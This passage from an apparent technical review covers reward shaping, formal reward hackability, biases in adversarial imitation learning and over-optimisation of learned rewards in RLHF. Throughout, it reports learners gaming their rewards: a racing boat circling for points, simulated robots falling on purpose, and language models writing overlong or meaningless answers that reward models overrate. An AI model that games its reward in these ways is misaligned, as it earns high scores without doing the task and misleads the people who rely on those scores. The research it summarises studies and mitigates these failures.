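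Shaping has a more serious limit when every attempt fails. If a failed episode earns nothing, γ is 1 and the potential is zero at the end, then every failed episode from the same start has a shaped return of −Φ(s₀), however close the learner came to succeeding. A method that compares only the totals of whole episodes still gets the same total for each of these failures. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe language-model training as usually undiscounted, with the reward arriving only at the end of an answer, so this kind of shaping would not help GRPO with a group of failed answers.

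### Which bonuses make a reward hackable?

The formal definition of reward hacking by Skalse and colleagues explains why this limit is hard to avoid. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of policy π under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two rewards are unhackable on a set of policies if no switch from one policy in the set to another raises expected return under one reward while lowering it under the other. They are equivalent on the set if they put all of its policies in the same order, ties included, and a reward is trivial if it gives every policy in the set the same expected return. The main theorem applies to any set that contains an open set, which means, roughly, that it includes some policy together with every policy obtained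 by slightly adjusting its action probabilities. Any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on such a set are equivalent on it. The set of policies within any fixed margin of the best one qualifies, so the result still holds when only good policies are considered.

Skalse and colleagues give a short proof for policies that can remember a coin toss. If two non-trivial rewards are unhackable, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. A mixture can follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the mixture's expected return rises steadily from the minimum to the maximum under each reward. Any other policy π therefore has the same expected return as one mixture, λ = α, under the first reward and one mixture, λ = β, under the second. If α were smaller than β, the mixture halfway between them would have a higher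 return than π under the first reward and a lower one under the second, which would make the pair hackable. The same argument, reversed, rules out a larger α. So α and β are equal for every policy, and both rewards rank policies in the same order. The proof for policies without this memory is longer.

Potential-based shaping satisfies the theorem because it subtracts the same constant from every policy's return, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number also preserves the ranking. Most other bonuses change the ranking somewhere, and any such change makes the original and modified rewards a hackable pair unless one of them is trivial.

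Two policies that never succeed both have a true return of zero. A designer who wants the learner to prefer the more promising one needs a bonus that gives it a higher total return. Any such bonus breaks a tie in the true reward, so the new reward and the true reward are not equivalent, and by the theorem they are hackable over the full set of policies. Shaping with a potential avoids this only because it leaves the two policies' total returns equal.

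The theorem is less restrictive for a finite set of policies. Skalse and colleagues use the example of a cleaning robot whose true reward is 1 for each of three rooms it cleans. If the robot must choose a fixed set of rooms, rewarding it only for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. Rewarding only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone then earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, even though its true reward is lower. If the robot can act randomly, rewarding the attic and the bedroom is hackable too. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, cleans the attic half the time and skips the bedroom has a true return of 1.5 but earns only 0.5 under this reward, while one that cleans just the attic has a true return of 1 and earns 1.

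The paper also proves that for any finite set containing policies that behave differently, some non-trivial, non-equivalent reward is unhackable with respect to the true one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition for this result, requiring that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. A policy's visit counts record how often it is expected to take each action in each state. Expected return is a linear function of these counts, so along a line a second reward can only keep the order of the policies, reverse it or make them all equal. The same paper extends the theory to learners that train inside an imperfect model of their environment, where it finds a similar impossibility but no counterpart to the guarantee for finite sets.

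Hacking may not occur even when a pair of reward functions is hackable. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict, because it counts behaviours that a learner would never find. For example, an agent trained to wash dishes might in principle solve climate change, earning little proxy reward and a great deal of true reward, but training on dishes is very unlikely to produce that behaviour. In practice, the risk of hacking depends on whether training reaches the misordered policies.

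### Distance to the goal

*Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) studies a learner that has to finish an episode close to a goal. The natural shaped reward is 1 for success and otherwise minus the final distance to the goal. Apart from a constant and the small distance allowed for success, this is the original reward plus a potential that the designer has not set to zero at the end. Because that potential remains, a failed episode earns more reward the closer it ends to the goal.

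Reaching the goal still earns the most, so the optimum is unchanged, but the order of the other policies changes. Suppose one policy always stops 1 metre from the goal, on the wrong side of a wall. Another reaches the goal one time in twenty and otherwise ends 10 metres away. Under the true reward, the second policy scores higher, 0.05 to 0. Under the shaped reward, the first scores −1 and the second scores 0.05 − 9.5 = −9.45. A learner that improves in small steps settles by the wall, which is a local optimum because every small change in its route lowers its score.

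Trott and colleagues first showed that a penalty for ending near the trap, which they call an anti-goal, frees the learner. In a real task the designer doesn't know where the traps are, so their method, Sibling Rivalry, estimates them from the learner's own behaviour. It runs two attempts with the same start and the same goal, and each attempt uses the other's end point as its anti-goal. A failed attempt earns

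min[0, −(distance to the goal) + (distance to the anti-goal)]

Suppose the goal is at position 0 on a line and one attempt stops at 2. A second attempt that stops at 6 earns −6 + 4 = −2. If it had stopped at −6, equally far from the goal on the other side, it would have earned 0, because −6 + 8 = 2 and the formula caps the reward for failure at 0. The method thus favours failures that explore somewhere new. The cap keeps every failure below the 1 that a success earns, so a learner can't earn more by moving away from its sibling than by reaching the goal.

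The method also updates on the closer of the two attempts only if that attempt reached the goal or the two ended within a set distance of each other. Otherwise the learner would keep reinforcing attempts that end in the trap. As the learner starts to succeed regularly, the reward approaches the original one.

In a two-dimensional maze, a standard learner with the plain distance reward kept entering a corridor near the goal and failed in all five runs. It found the goal in all five runs with Sibling Rivalry, and in one of five with hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed attempt as if its end point had been the goal. In a second maze, a simulated four-legged robot had to get around a wall. It found the goal in two of five runs with a curiosity bonus for reaching situations it predicted badly, and in three of five with hindsight replay, though without reaching a high success rate.

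A distance reward can trap a learner even without a wall in the way. In another task, the learner moved around a 13 × 13 grid of pixels and switched them on or off to copy a target picture. No correct move increases the distance to the target, yet the plain distance reward still failed. A new learner acts almost at random, and switching on a random pixel usually makes the picture worse, so it learned never to switch one on. Learners building block structures in Minecraft stopped placing blocks after about 1,000 episodes for the same reason. Sibling Rivalry overcame both traps, although hindsight replay also learned the pixel task quickly.

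In the longest U-shaped mazes, where almost every point on the way to the goal scores worse than the trap, the remedy's success depended heavily on choosing the right threshold. The range of thresholds that work narrows as the distance measure fits the task less well. Trott and colleagues also had to start two attempts from the same conditions, which is easier in a simulator than in the real world.

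### When the original reward is wrong

The guarantee that extra reward won't change which behaviour is best also holds when the original reward is faulty. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a learner trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. The learner found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

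The boat circles for a different reason than the bicycle. Randløv and Alstrøm created the bicycle's loop with their bonus, and penalising movement away from the goal would have removed it. The game's own score already rewarded the boat's loop in the lagoon. If a designer added a potential for progress around the course, each lap of the lagoon would earn no net shaping reward but would still collect the three targets. The potential might steer the learner towards the finish early in training, and the learner might even settle on finishing, but circling would remain the better policy.

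To make finishing the race the best policy, the designer has to change how the reward ranks policies, for instance by adding a prize for finishing that is larger than any reward available in the lagoon. OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations, since most people would try to complete the course, or adding a small amount of human feedback. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a guarantee for one such repair. Under the paper's assumptions, the repaired reward and the true reward are unhackable on a set of just two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under the repaired reward. This is far weaker than agreement over all policies, but it means the repaired reward cannot rank its best policy above the reference policy when the true reward ranks them the other way round.

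## What happens when the overseer is trained along with the learner?

OpenAI's first suggestion for the boat race, learning from human demonstrations, needs no written reward. The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which trains the learner to predict what the expert did in each recorded situation. It tends to need a lot of data, because each small mistake takes the learner further from the recorded situations, leaving it with no example to copy. Adversarial imitation learning lets the learner act for itself, trains a discriminator to tell its behaviour from the expert's, and uses the discriminator's output as the reward.

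Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced the standard method, known as GAIL, which borrows its design from GANs. The designer supplies recordings of an expert, and training then repeats three steps:

1. The learner acts in its environment, which produces a record of the states it visited and the action it took in each.
2. The discriminator takes a small step towards telling these state-action pairs from the expert's.
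3. The learner takes a small step towards actions that the discriminator attributes to the expert. A limit on how far its behaviour can change in one step protects it from noisy gradients.

D is again the probability that the discriminator's input is real, which here means that the pair came from the expert. Ho and Ermon use the opposite convention, so D and 1 − D are swapped in their formulas.

They proved that with an ideal discriminator, GAIL minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the learner's visit counts and the expert's. In their tests on simulated robots, it almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance, even with very few demonstrations. On the hardest task, making a humanoid run, it matched the expert, while behavioural cloning never got above 60 per cent. However, *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports that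 while GAIL can learn from as few as 200 recorded expert steps, it may need 25 million steps of its own practice.

### Turning the verdict into a reward

GAIL's learner can't follow the gradient of the discriminator's output, D, as a GAN's generator does, because the environment's response to its actions comes in between. Instead, it receives a reward at every step and is trained to maximise the sum. Designers have mainly used three formulas for that reward. GAIL's own, −log(1 − D), is the GAN's minimax loss with the sign reversed, and log D is the non-saturating loss with the sign reversed. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a related method, uses log D − log(1 − D), which equals the discriminator's underlying score.

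All three formulas rise with D, so they all give a higher value to whichever of two actions looks more like the expert's. But when the discriminator can always tell the learner's actions from the expert's, −log(1 − D) saturates as the minimax loss does, while the other two formulas keep nearly all of the gap between actions.

By that measure −log(1 − D) is the worst choice. But an episode adds up the rewards of all its steps, so the size of a typical reward matters as well as the gaps between rewards. Consider a walking robot whose episodes last 1,000 steps unless it falls over, which ends the episode at once:

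| Reward per step | D = 0.01, falls at step 10 | D = 0.01, lasts 1,000 steps | D = 0.5, lasts 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | +0.1 | +10 | +693 |
| log D | −46 | −4,605 | −693 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −46 | −4,595 | 0 |

With −log(1 − D), the reward is never negative, so the learner gains by staying upright however little it resembles the expert. With log D, every step gives a negative reward, and falling over at step 10 avoids a loss of more than 4,500 points. Even a perfect imitator, which the discriminator can't distinguish from the expert (D = 0.5), loses 693 points over a full episode, far more than the robot that falls. With AIRL's formula, the perfect imitator scores higher than the robot that falls, but a beginner still gains by falling.

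A learner that falls on purpose is gaming its reward by exploiting a flaw in the formula that converts the discriminator's outputs into rewards. The discriminator itself has correctly identified every action as the learner's.

### Staying alive and giving up

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two faults survival bias and termination bias. Kostrikov and colleagues give a small example of survival bias. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The learner goes from state 2 back to state 1 once, so its path is 1, 2, 1, 2, goal. The move from 1 to 2 accounts for half the moves on both paths, so the best possible discriminator gives it D = 0.5. The move to the goal is half of the expert's moves but a quarter of the learner's, so it gets D = 2/3. The step back gets D = 0 because the expert never makes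 it. With GAIL's reward and a discount factor of 0.99, the learner's path earns 2.44, more than the 1.78 the expert's path earns.

Retraining the discriminator would not remove the loop. However many times the learner goes round, moves from 1 to 2 are exactly half of its moves, so the reward for each one stays at log 2, or 0.69. The reward for reaching the goal rises as the learner reaches it less often, but only to log(n + 2) for a learner that makes n loops. From state 2, looping forever is worth about 34.5, so finishing would not be worth more until the learner was making nearly a quadrillion loops.

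Kostrikov and colleagues showed how much of GAIL's apparent success this bias can explain. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot earns more the longer it hops without falling. The researchers replaced the discriminator with an untrained one that always returned 0.5, so the reward contained no information about the expert. The learner still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score and more than behavioural cloning achieved. But on tasks that the expert finishes quickly, the learner failed completely with GAIL's reward and 600 human demonstrations. In these tasks, a simulated robot arm had to reach a block in as few steps as possible, or push one block against another.

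*Addressing reward bias* argues that formulas like AIRL's, which can give positive or negative rewards, are unbiased and let the learner overcome both faults. That is plausible once the discriminator is unsure, but at D = 0.01 AIRL's reward is almost the same as log D. Kostrikov and colleagues report that AIRL learners often ended episodes early at the start of training, when the discriminator could easily tell them from the expert.

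Both biases arise because rewards stop when the episode ends, which is equivalent to giving a reward of zero at every later step. If a constant reward c continued forever, it would add c/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy and leave their order unchanged. When it stops after N steps, the amount it adds depends on N. In reward-shaping terms, the formula adds a constant potential that the designer forgot to set to zero at the end of the episode.

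Kostrikov and colleagues fix this with an absorbing state, which the learner enters when an episode ends and never leaves. The discriminator scores this state like any other:

- If the expert keeps walking and the learner falls, only the learner is ever in the absorbing state. Its D is low there, so the penalties continue and falling saves nothing.
- If the expert finishes early and the learner loops, the absorbing state is a sign of the expert. Its D is high, so finishing pays well.

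With this change, the robot arm quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out that the change is inconvenient in practice because the designer has to wrap each environment in extra code and turn a finite task into an endless one. Kostrikov and colleagues also tried calculating the endless sum with a formula, but training was much less stable.

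Two tests in *DERAIL* (2020) expose the fault in an implementation. In both, the learner can move between two states until time runs out, or end the episode early. Each step has a true reward of +1 in one test and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards ending early does well when the reward is −1 and badly when it is +1, and one biased towards survival does the reverse. A benchmark with only one kind of task can therefore make a biased method look good.

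The broadest evidence comes from *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), for which Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 500,000 learners on ten tasks while varying over 50 design choices. In five of the tasks, better behaviour goes with longer episodes. On these, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other formulas when there was no absorbing state, but its advantage disappeared when there was one. With the absorbing state, AIRL's reward did best on every task where a trained program had supplied the demonstrations, and log D was only slightly behind. On those tasks, the formulas that keep larger gaps between rejected actions had an advantage once the absorbing state removed the survival bonus.

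### Keeping the discriminator from winning outright

The absorbing state corrects the size of the rewards, but the discriminator can still become too good at telling the learner from the expert. Orsini and colleagues gave their learners 11 demonstrations per task and kept only every twentieth step, so little data that a neural network can memorise it. A discriminator that has memorised the expert's data can confidently reject everything else, and its scores then give little information about which rejected actions are closer to the expert's.

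One response is to limit how sharply the discriminator's output can change. Kostrikov and colleagues did this with a gradient penalty, as in the later Wasserstein GANs. Spectral normalisation, which limits how far each layer of the network can stretch its input, has a similar effect and worked best overall for Orsini and colleagues. To their surprise, two ordinary techniques from supervised learning did about as well as the gradient penalty. These were dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which pulls its parameters towards zero. On the four easiest tasks, learners did very well without any such limits.

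Designers can also slow the discriminator's training. When Orsini and colleagues put no limits on the network itself, the discriminator's best learning rate was 100 to 300 times lower than the learner's. However, doubling the number of discriminator updates slightly improved results on tasks with a simulated hand.

A third option is to give the learner a head start. Ho and Ermon expected that starting from behavioural cloning would speed GAIL up considerably, but when Orsini and colleagues tried it, they found only a very small gain on most tasks. The learner began well but usually got worse within the first updates, because it was guided by a discriminator and a network estimating future reward, both of which started from random parameters.

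Human demonstrations made all of this harder. On the two tasks that had them, opening a door and hammering a nail, the discriminator worked best when it was smaller, slower and more tightly limited, which suggests that a less restricted one was picking up quirks of the human recordings. The learner also couldn't reproduce the recordings exactly, because its episodes always lasted 200 steps and the human ones varied in length. The reward −log(1 − D) did best on these tasks. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this is because the Jensen–Shannon divergence has a maximum, while AIRL's reward corresponds to KL(learner‖expert), which is infinite if the learner visits any state that the expert never does, but two tasks are too few to settle the explanation. The learner is in a similar position to Christiano's clumsy block-stacker, for which he proposed changing the demonstrations instead.

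### Discriminators for language models

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye et al., 2025) applied the idea to distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns from a large one (the teacher). The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, whose text is available but not the probabilities behind it. The usual method then is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers. *SODA* (2026), which proposes an alternative, describes this method as simple and stable. But fine-tuning this way never shows the student how its own answers fall short.

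In generative adversarial distillation (GAD), the student answers a prompt eight times and a discriminator gives each answer a numerical score s. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output for the score. For each prompt it learns to score the teacher's answer above the student's, by lowering

−log σ(s_teacher − s_student)

where σ is the sigmoid function. Like the relativistic GAN loss, this depends only on the difference between the two scores. The student's reward is s itself, and GRPO trains the student on it.

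This design avoids several of the problems above. The reward doesn't pass through a sigmoid, so it doesn't saturate. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so it doesn't matter if all eight scores are extremely low, as long as they differ. The discriminator gives each answer a single score, so a longer answer doesn't get more reward just for having more steps.

The discriminator can still be too strong. Ye and colleagues first fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers for one pass through the data while training the discriminator alongside it. They tested what happens without each half of this warm-up, using a student with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4o graded the answers to 500 prompts from real user conversations:

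| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None (original student) | 48.7 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 49.2 |
| GAD | 50.8 |
| GAD without the student's warm-up | 49.7 |
| GAD without the discriminator's warm-up | 49.0 |

When the student had no warm-up, it started so far from the teacher that the discriminator could easily tell them apart. Without a warm-up for the discriminator, GAD did no better than fine-tuning, which agrees with what Orsini and colleagues saw in robots. Pairing a 3-billion-parameter student with a 7-billion-parameter discriminator, instead of one its own size, lowered the student's score from 48.9 to 47.8.

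The best student, with 14 billion parameters, scored 52.1 against the teacher's 51.7. Human judges also preferred GAD's answers, which won more than half of the comparisons and lost fewer than 30 per cent in almost every pairing.

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, train a model to reason from expert answers alone, for tasks where no program can check the result. The overseer, called the critic, is a language model that reasons before giving its verdict. At first it saw one answer and judged whether the expert or the learner had written it. As the learner improved, the critic could only guess, so its verdicts became mostly noise and training became unstable. In the final method, RARO, the critic sees an expert answer and a learner's answer to the same question and either picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. The learner gets a reward of 1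 if the critic picks its answer and a smaller, adjustable reward for a tie. Cai and colleagues found the tie option crucial for performance.

RARO's reward has only three possible values, so it can be identical across answers in a way that GAD's score can't. If the critic picks the expert every time, all the learner's answers get zero and GRPO has no differences to learn from. This may be less likely because the critic and the learner are the same network with different instructions, so neither can easily become far more capable than the other.

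Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks. In Countdown, where the model must combine four integers to make 24, it beat the methods that don't use a verifier by 13.7 per cent in accuracy and nearly matched training with one. The gains were 8.2 per cent in accuracy on general mathematics and 19.1 per cent in win rate on poetry, where GPT-5 compared the poems with the expert's. The mathematical results are the most informative about gaming, because a learner that only fooled the critic would have earned reward without getting more answers right.

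### Does a moving overseer remove exploits?

Reward models for language models are usually trained once and then frozen, so the learner can keep exploiting any flaw it finds. Ye and colleagues argue that a discriminator that adapts to the student is less vulnerable to this, and they compared the two. For the frozen version, they fine-tuned the student for one pass, trained a discriminator on its answers for two passes, then used it as a fixed reward model. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, close to the limit of 1,536 and far longer than the teacher's. With a discriminator that kept learning, answer length stayed stable throughout training.

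A result by Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, explains why. They proved that the ideal score for an answer y to a prompt x is

s(x, y) = log[τ(y | x) / q(y | x)] + c(x)

where τ is the teacher's probability of giving that answer, q is the probability under the student answers that the discriminator trains on, and c(x) is the same for every answer to the prompt. If the student starts giving some answer twice as often, its ideal score falls by log 2, or 0.69. Overlong answers therefore lose value as the student produces more of them, because length becomes a sign of the student. A frozen discriminator keeps paying the original price.

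The ratio rewards resemblance to the teacher, so this correction can't stop the student from earning reward for mistakes the teacher often makes. It also can't fix a fault outside the discriminator, such as the loop in the example from Kostrikov and colleagues, which no amount of retraining removes.

Even the improvement in length was incomplete. On the user conversations, the 14-billion-parameter student averaged 322 tokens before training and 439 after GAD, while the teacher averaged 329. GPT-4o was instructed to consider the level of detail, so some of the student's lead over its teacher may come from longer answers. Ye and colleagues also reported the saved version of each model with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose answers were of acceptable length, so they were still guarding by hand against the exploit that the moving discriminator was meant to remove.

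An overseer that keeps training can also forget what it learned earlier. Ma and colleagues give the example of a student that hallucinates, learns to stop, and starts refusing to answer instead. A discriminator trained only on the latest answers then gets refusals and no hallucinations. Its scores for hallucinations can drift, and the student may be rewarded for them again. The GAN generator that moved from one cluster of the data to the next followed a similar cycle.

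To fix this, they keep a pool of recent comparisons between teacher and student and draw half of each discriminator batch from it. The student still trains only on fresh answers. With the same amount of discriminator training, this improved results by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points over using fresh answers alone, for two students with three different judges. The discriminator also became steadier. Its accuracy on fresh answers fell below chance once with the pool, compared with six times without it. Below-chance accuracy means that the discriminator scored the student's answers above the teacher's more often than not.

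Others had arrived at similar solutions. RARO's critic trains on a store of all past answers, for the same reason. Kostrikov and colleagues trained their discriminator on everything the learner had done so far, and Orsini and colleagues found that larger stores worked better.

Old examples make the overseer a little more like a frozen one, which biases its reward. In a worked example by Ma and colleagues, the teacher gives answer A 80 per cent of the time and answer B 20 per cent, while the current student does the opposite. The ideal score for A is then 2.77 higher than for B. If the student recently gave the two equally often and half the discriminator's examples of student answers come from that period, the gap shrinks to 2.01. A still scores higher, but by less than is ideal for the current student. Ma and colleagues' proof that old examples make the reward more accurate assumes that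 they reduce noise more than they add bias. Whether that holds depends on how quickly the student is changing and how old the examples are.

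## Where should a learned reward level off?

Designers who can't keep retraining a reward model can still choose how much each score is worth to the learner.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict which of two answers to a prompt people prefer. Most designers assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is σ(r_A − r_B), where r is the reward model's score and σ is the sigmoid function. A lead of 2 points gives a probability of 0.88, and a lead of 4 points gives 0.98. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this training constrains only the differences between scores. Adding 100 points to the score of every answer to one prompt would leave the predictions unchanged, so a score means little except in comparison with another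 score for the same prompt.

The learner then trains to raise its expected score, usually with a penalty for KL divergence from its initial model. The penalty discourages it from producing text unlike the reward model's training data.

### The score rises while quality falls

With enough training, a learner can find answers that the reward model overrates. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from Gemma2-2B, a small language model. When asked for slides on chip design in aerospace and defence, it wrote a mostly meaningless string of technical and aerospace words. When asked to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas, it praised the Caribbean at length without comparing prices. During such training, known as over-optimisation, the reward model's score keeps climbing while independent judges rate the answers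 lower and lower.

Measuring where a learned reward should level off requires far more human judgements than researchers can usually afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then used the labels to train and test smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a learner against each proxy and tracked the learner's gold score.

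They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, leaving the learner itself unchanged. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score followed these formulas:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α reflects how fast quality rises at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000.

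Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the gold score, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a learner with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion. Like early stopping, the KL penalty made the learner settle at a lower KL divergence, but it didn't raise the gold score at any given divergence.

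Random noise in the proxy doesn't by itself explain the fall in the gold score. Gao and colleagues show that if gold scores are normally distributed and the proxy adds independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for the proxy still raises the gold score, though some of the selection is wasted on noise. For the gold score to fall, the noise must be distributed differently or the errors must depend on the answers, so that strong optimisation leads to answers the proxy overrates.

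Similar curves have since appeared in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, measuring quality by win rates judged by GPT-4. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) finds the same rise and decay when a model grades answers against a written checklist (a rubric) and the learner is then given prompts unlike those it trained on. This may be partly because rubrics mostly reward what an answer includes. In the collections that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses, 90.2 per cent of the weight goes to things an answer should contain. Training raised the share of these criteria that answers met from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share met for criteria about things to avoid fell from 51.6 to 49.6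 per cent. Answers also grew longer and contained more incorrect claims, though these correlations don't prove that the rubrics caused the errors.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score a proxy could achieve grew roughly as a constant plus a multiple of √(log M). For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 99.0 per cent for growth in proportion to log M and 57.1 per cent for growth in proportion to M. The square-root formula fitted clearly better than log M only for the larger proxies.

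Their theory explains why returns diminish so sharply. It treats the true qualities of the answers as draws from a normal distribution, and the best of n such draws exceeds the average by about √(2 log n) standard deviations. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the data can't help the learner choose among more than that. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), 500 times as much data would raise it by only about 40 per cent. The theory also suggests letting the KL divergence grow no faster than log M, because the data can't support further gains beyond that. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and a mathematical reweighting of sampled answers, so Aouad and colleagues leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

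### One score, three rewards

More data moves the peak slowly. A cheaper option is to reduce what the learner earns from very high scores.

Let c be the centred score, r − r₀, where r₀ is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(c) is the probability that people would prefer the learner's answer to the reference. A designer can use c itself as the reward, or σ(c), or log σ(c). The slope shows how much each one pays for a small improvement in the score:

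| Reward | Slope at c = −4 | Slope at c = 0 | Slope at c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, c | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sigmoid, σ(c) | 0.018 | 0.25 | 0.018 |
| Log-sigmoid, log σ(c) | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.018 |

All three rank the answers to a prompt the same way. The log-sigmoid has the shape of the non-saturating GAN loss, which is steep where outputs score badly and nearly flat where they score well.

The difference matters most when the learner has to trade reward against the KL penalty. The ideal policy then multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(u/γ), where u is the reward and γ is the strength of the penalty. With γ set to 1, the table shows how much a better answer gains on a worse one, depending on each answer's predicted chance of beating the reference:

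| Reward | From 0.001 to 0.01 | From 0.99 to 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 10.1 times | 10.1 times |
| Sigmoid | 1.009 times | 1.009 times |
| Log-sigmoid | 10 times | 1.009 times |

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) uses the right-hand case to criticise the raw score. If the reference is already good, people would hardly notice the difference between the two answers, and the reward model probably can't detect it reliably. The raw score still makes the second answer ten times as likely relative to the first.

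### The log-sigmoid reward

Wang and colleagues derive the log-sigmoid by defining the goal as producing good answers, where an answer is good if people would prefer it to the reference. By Bayes' rule, the ideal policy is proportional to the starting model's probability of giving an answer times σ(c), the probability that the answer is good. The designer can vary the strength of this reweighting by raising σ(c) to the power 1/γ. Matching this policy to the exponential formula gives u = log σ(c).

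The derivation also shows how to combine several reward models. Adding log-sigmoids multiplies the probabilities, which gives the probability that an answer is good in every respect if the judgements are independent. Suppose one answer has a 0.9 chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and on harmlessness, while another has chances of 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw scores add up to the same total, but the first answer's combined probability is 1.8 times the second's, because with the log-sigmoid an extreme score on one measure can no longer make up for a poor score on the other.

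The transformation works only if the designer sets the reference well. If the reference is too low, the reward levels off while the answers are still poor. If it is too high, every answer lies on the straight part of the curve and the transformation has no effect. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they used the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores, estimated from 64 sampled answers per prompt.

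They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on a public dataset of human preferences, using a reward model with 220 million parameters and a range of KL penalties. Two overseers not used in the training judged the results: a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, and a larger PaLM 2 model that compared pairs of answers. At every distance from the starting model, the log-sigmoid did better than the raw score according to both judges. Fewer of its answers had very low or very high scores. The learner also relied less on two known shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. The first judge may share some of the errors of the reward model used in training, since both learned from the same data, so it is useful that the second judge agreed.

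The transformation needed both centring and the log-sigmoid. Centring alone changed nothing, as expected of a constant shift. The log-sigmoid alone made performance worse, because it levels off at a score of zero, and that zero is arbitrary for each prompt.

Levelling off at the top does not correct reward errors lower down. If a shortcut lifts an answer from c = 0 to c = 4, the raw reward rises by 4 points and the log-sigmoid by about 0.7. But if the same shortcut lifts a bad answer from −4 to 0, the log-sigmoid still rises by 3.3. A learner that starts far below the reference can therefore earn most of the available reward by exploiting a flaw that works on poor answers.

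### The sigmoid reward

Fu and colleagues prefer the plain sigmoid because they think a reward should be bounded above and below, rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method compares each of the learner's answers with reference answers from the model it started from, so the centred score starts near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. Fu and colleagues use ten reference answers by default but found that one was enough.

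They trained Gemma2-2B on about 33,000 examples with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which a second network, the critic, predicts future reward. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the results after one pass through the data. The win rates are against the starting model, with an adjustment for length, and the MT-Bench scores are out of 10:

| Reward used in training | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | MT-Bench score |
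|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1 | 1.93 |
| Score clipped around its running mean | 0.0 | 1.26 |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6 | 4.82 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8 | 5.06 |

Clipping failed completely even though it limits the reward. A likely reason is that the limits were one standard deviation either side of the running mean, so the ceiling rose with the learner's scores. A fixed ceiling did reduce hacking in a separate test by Fu and colleagues.

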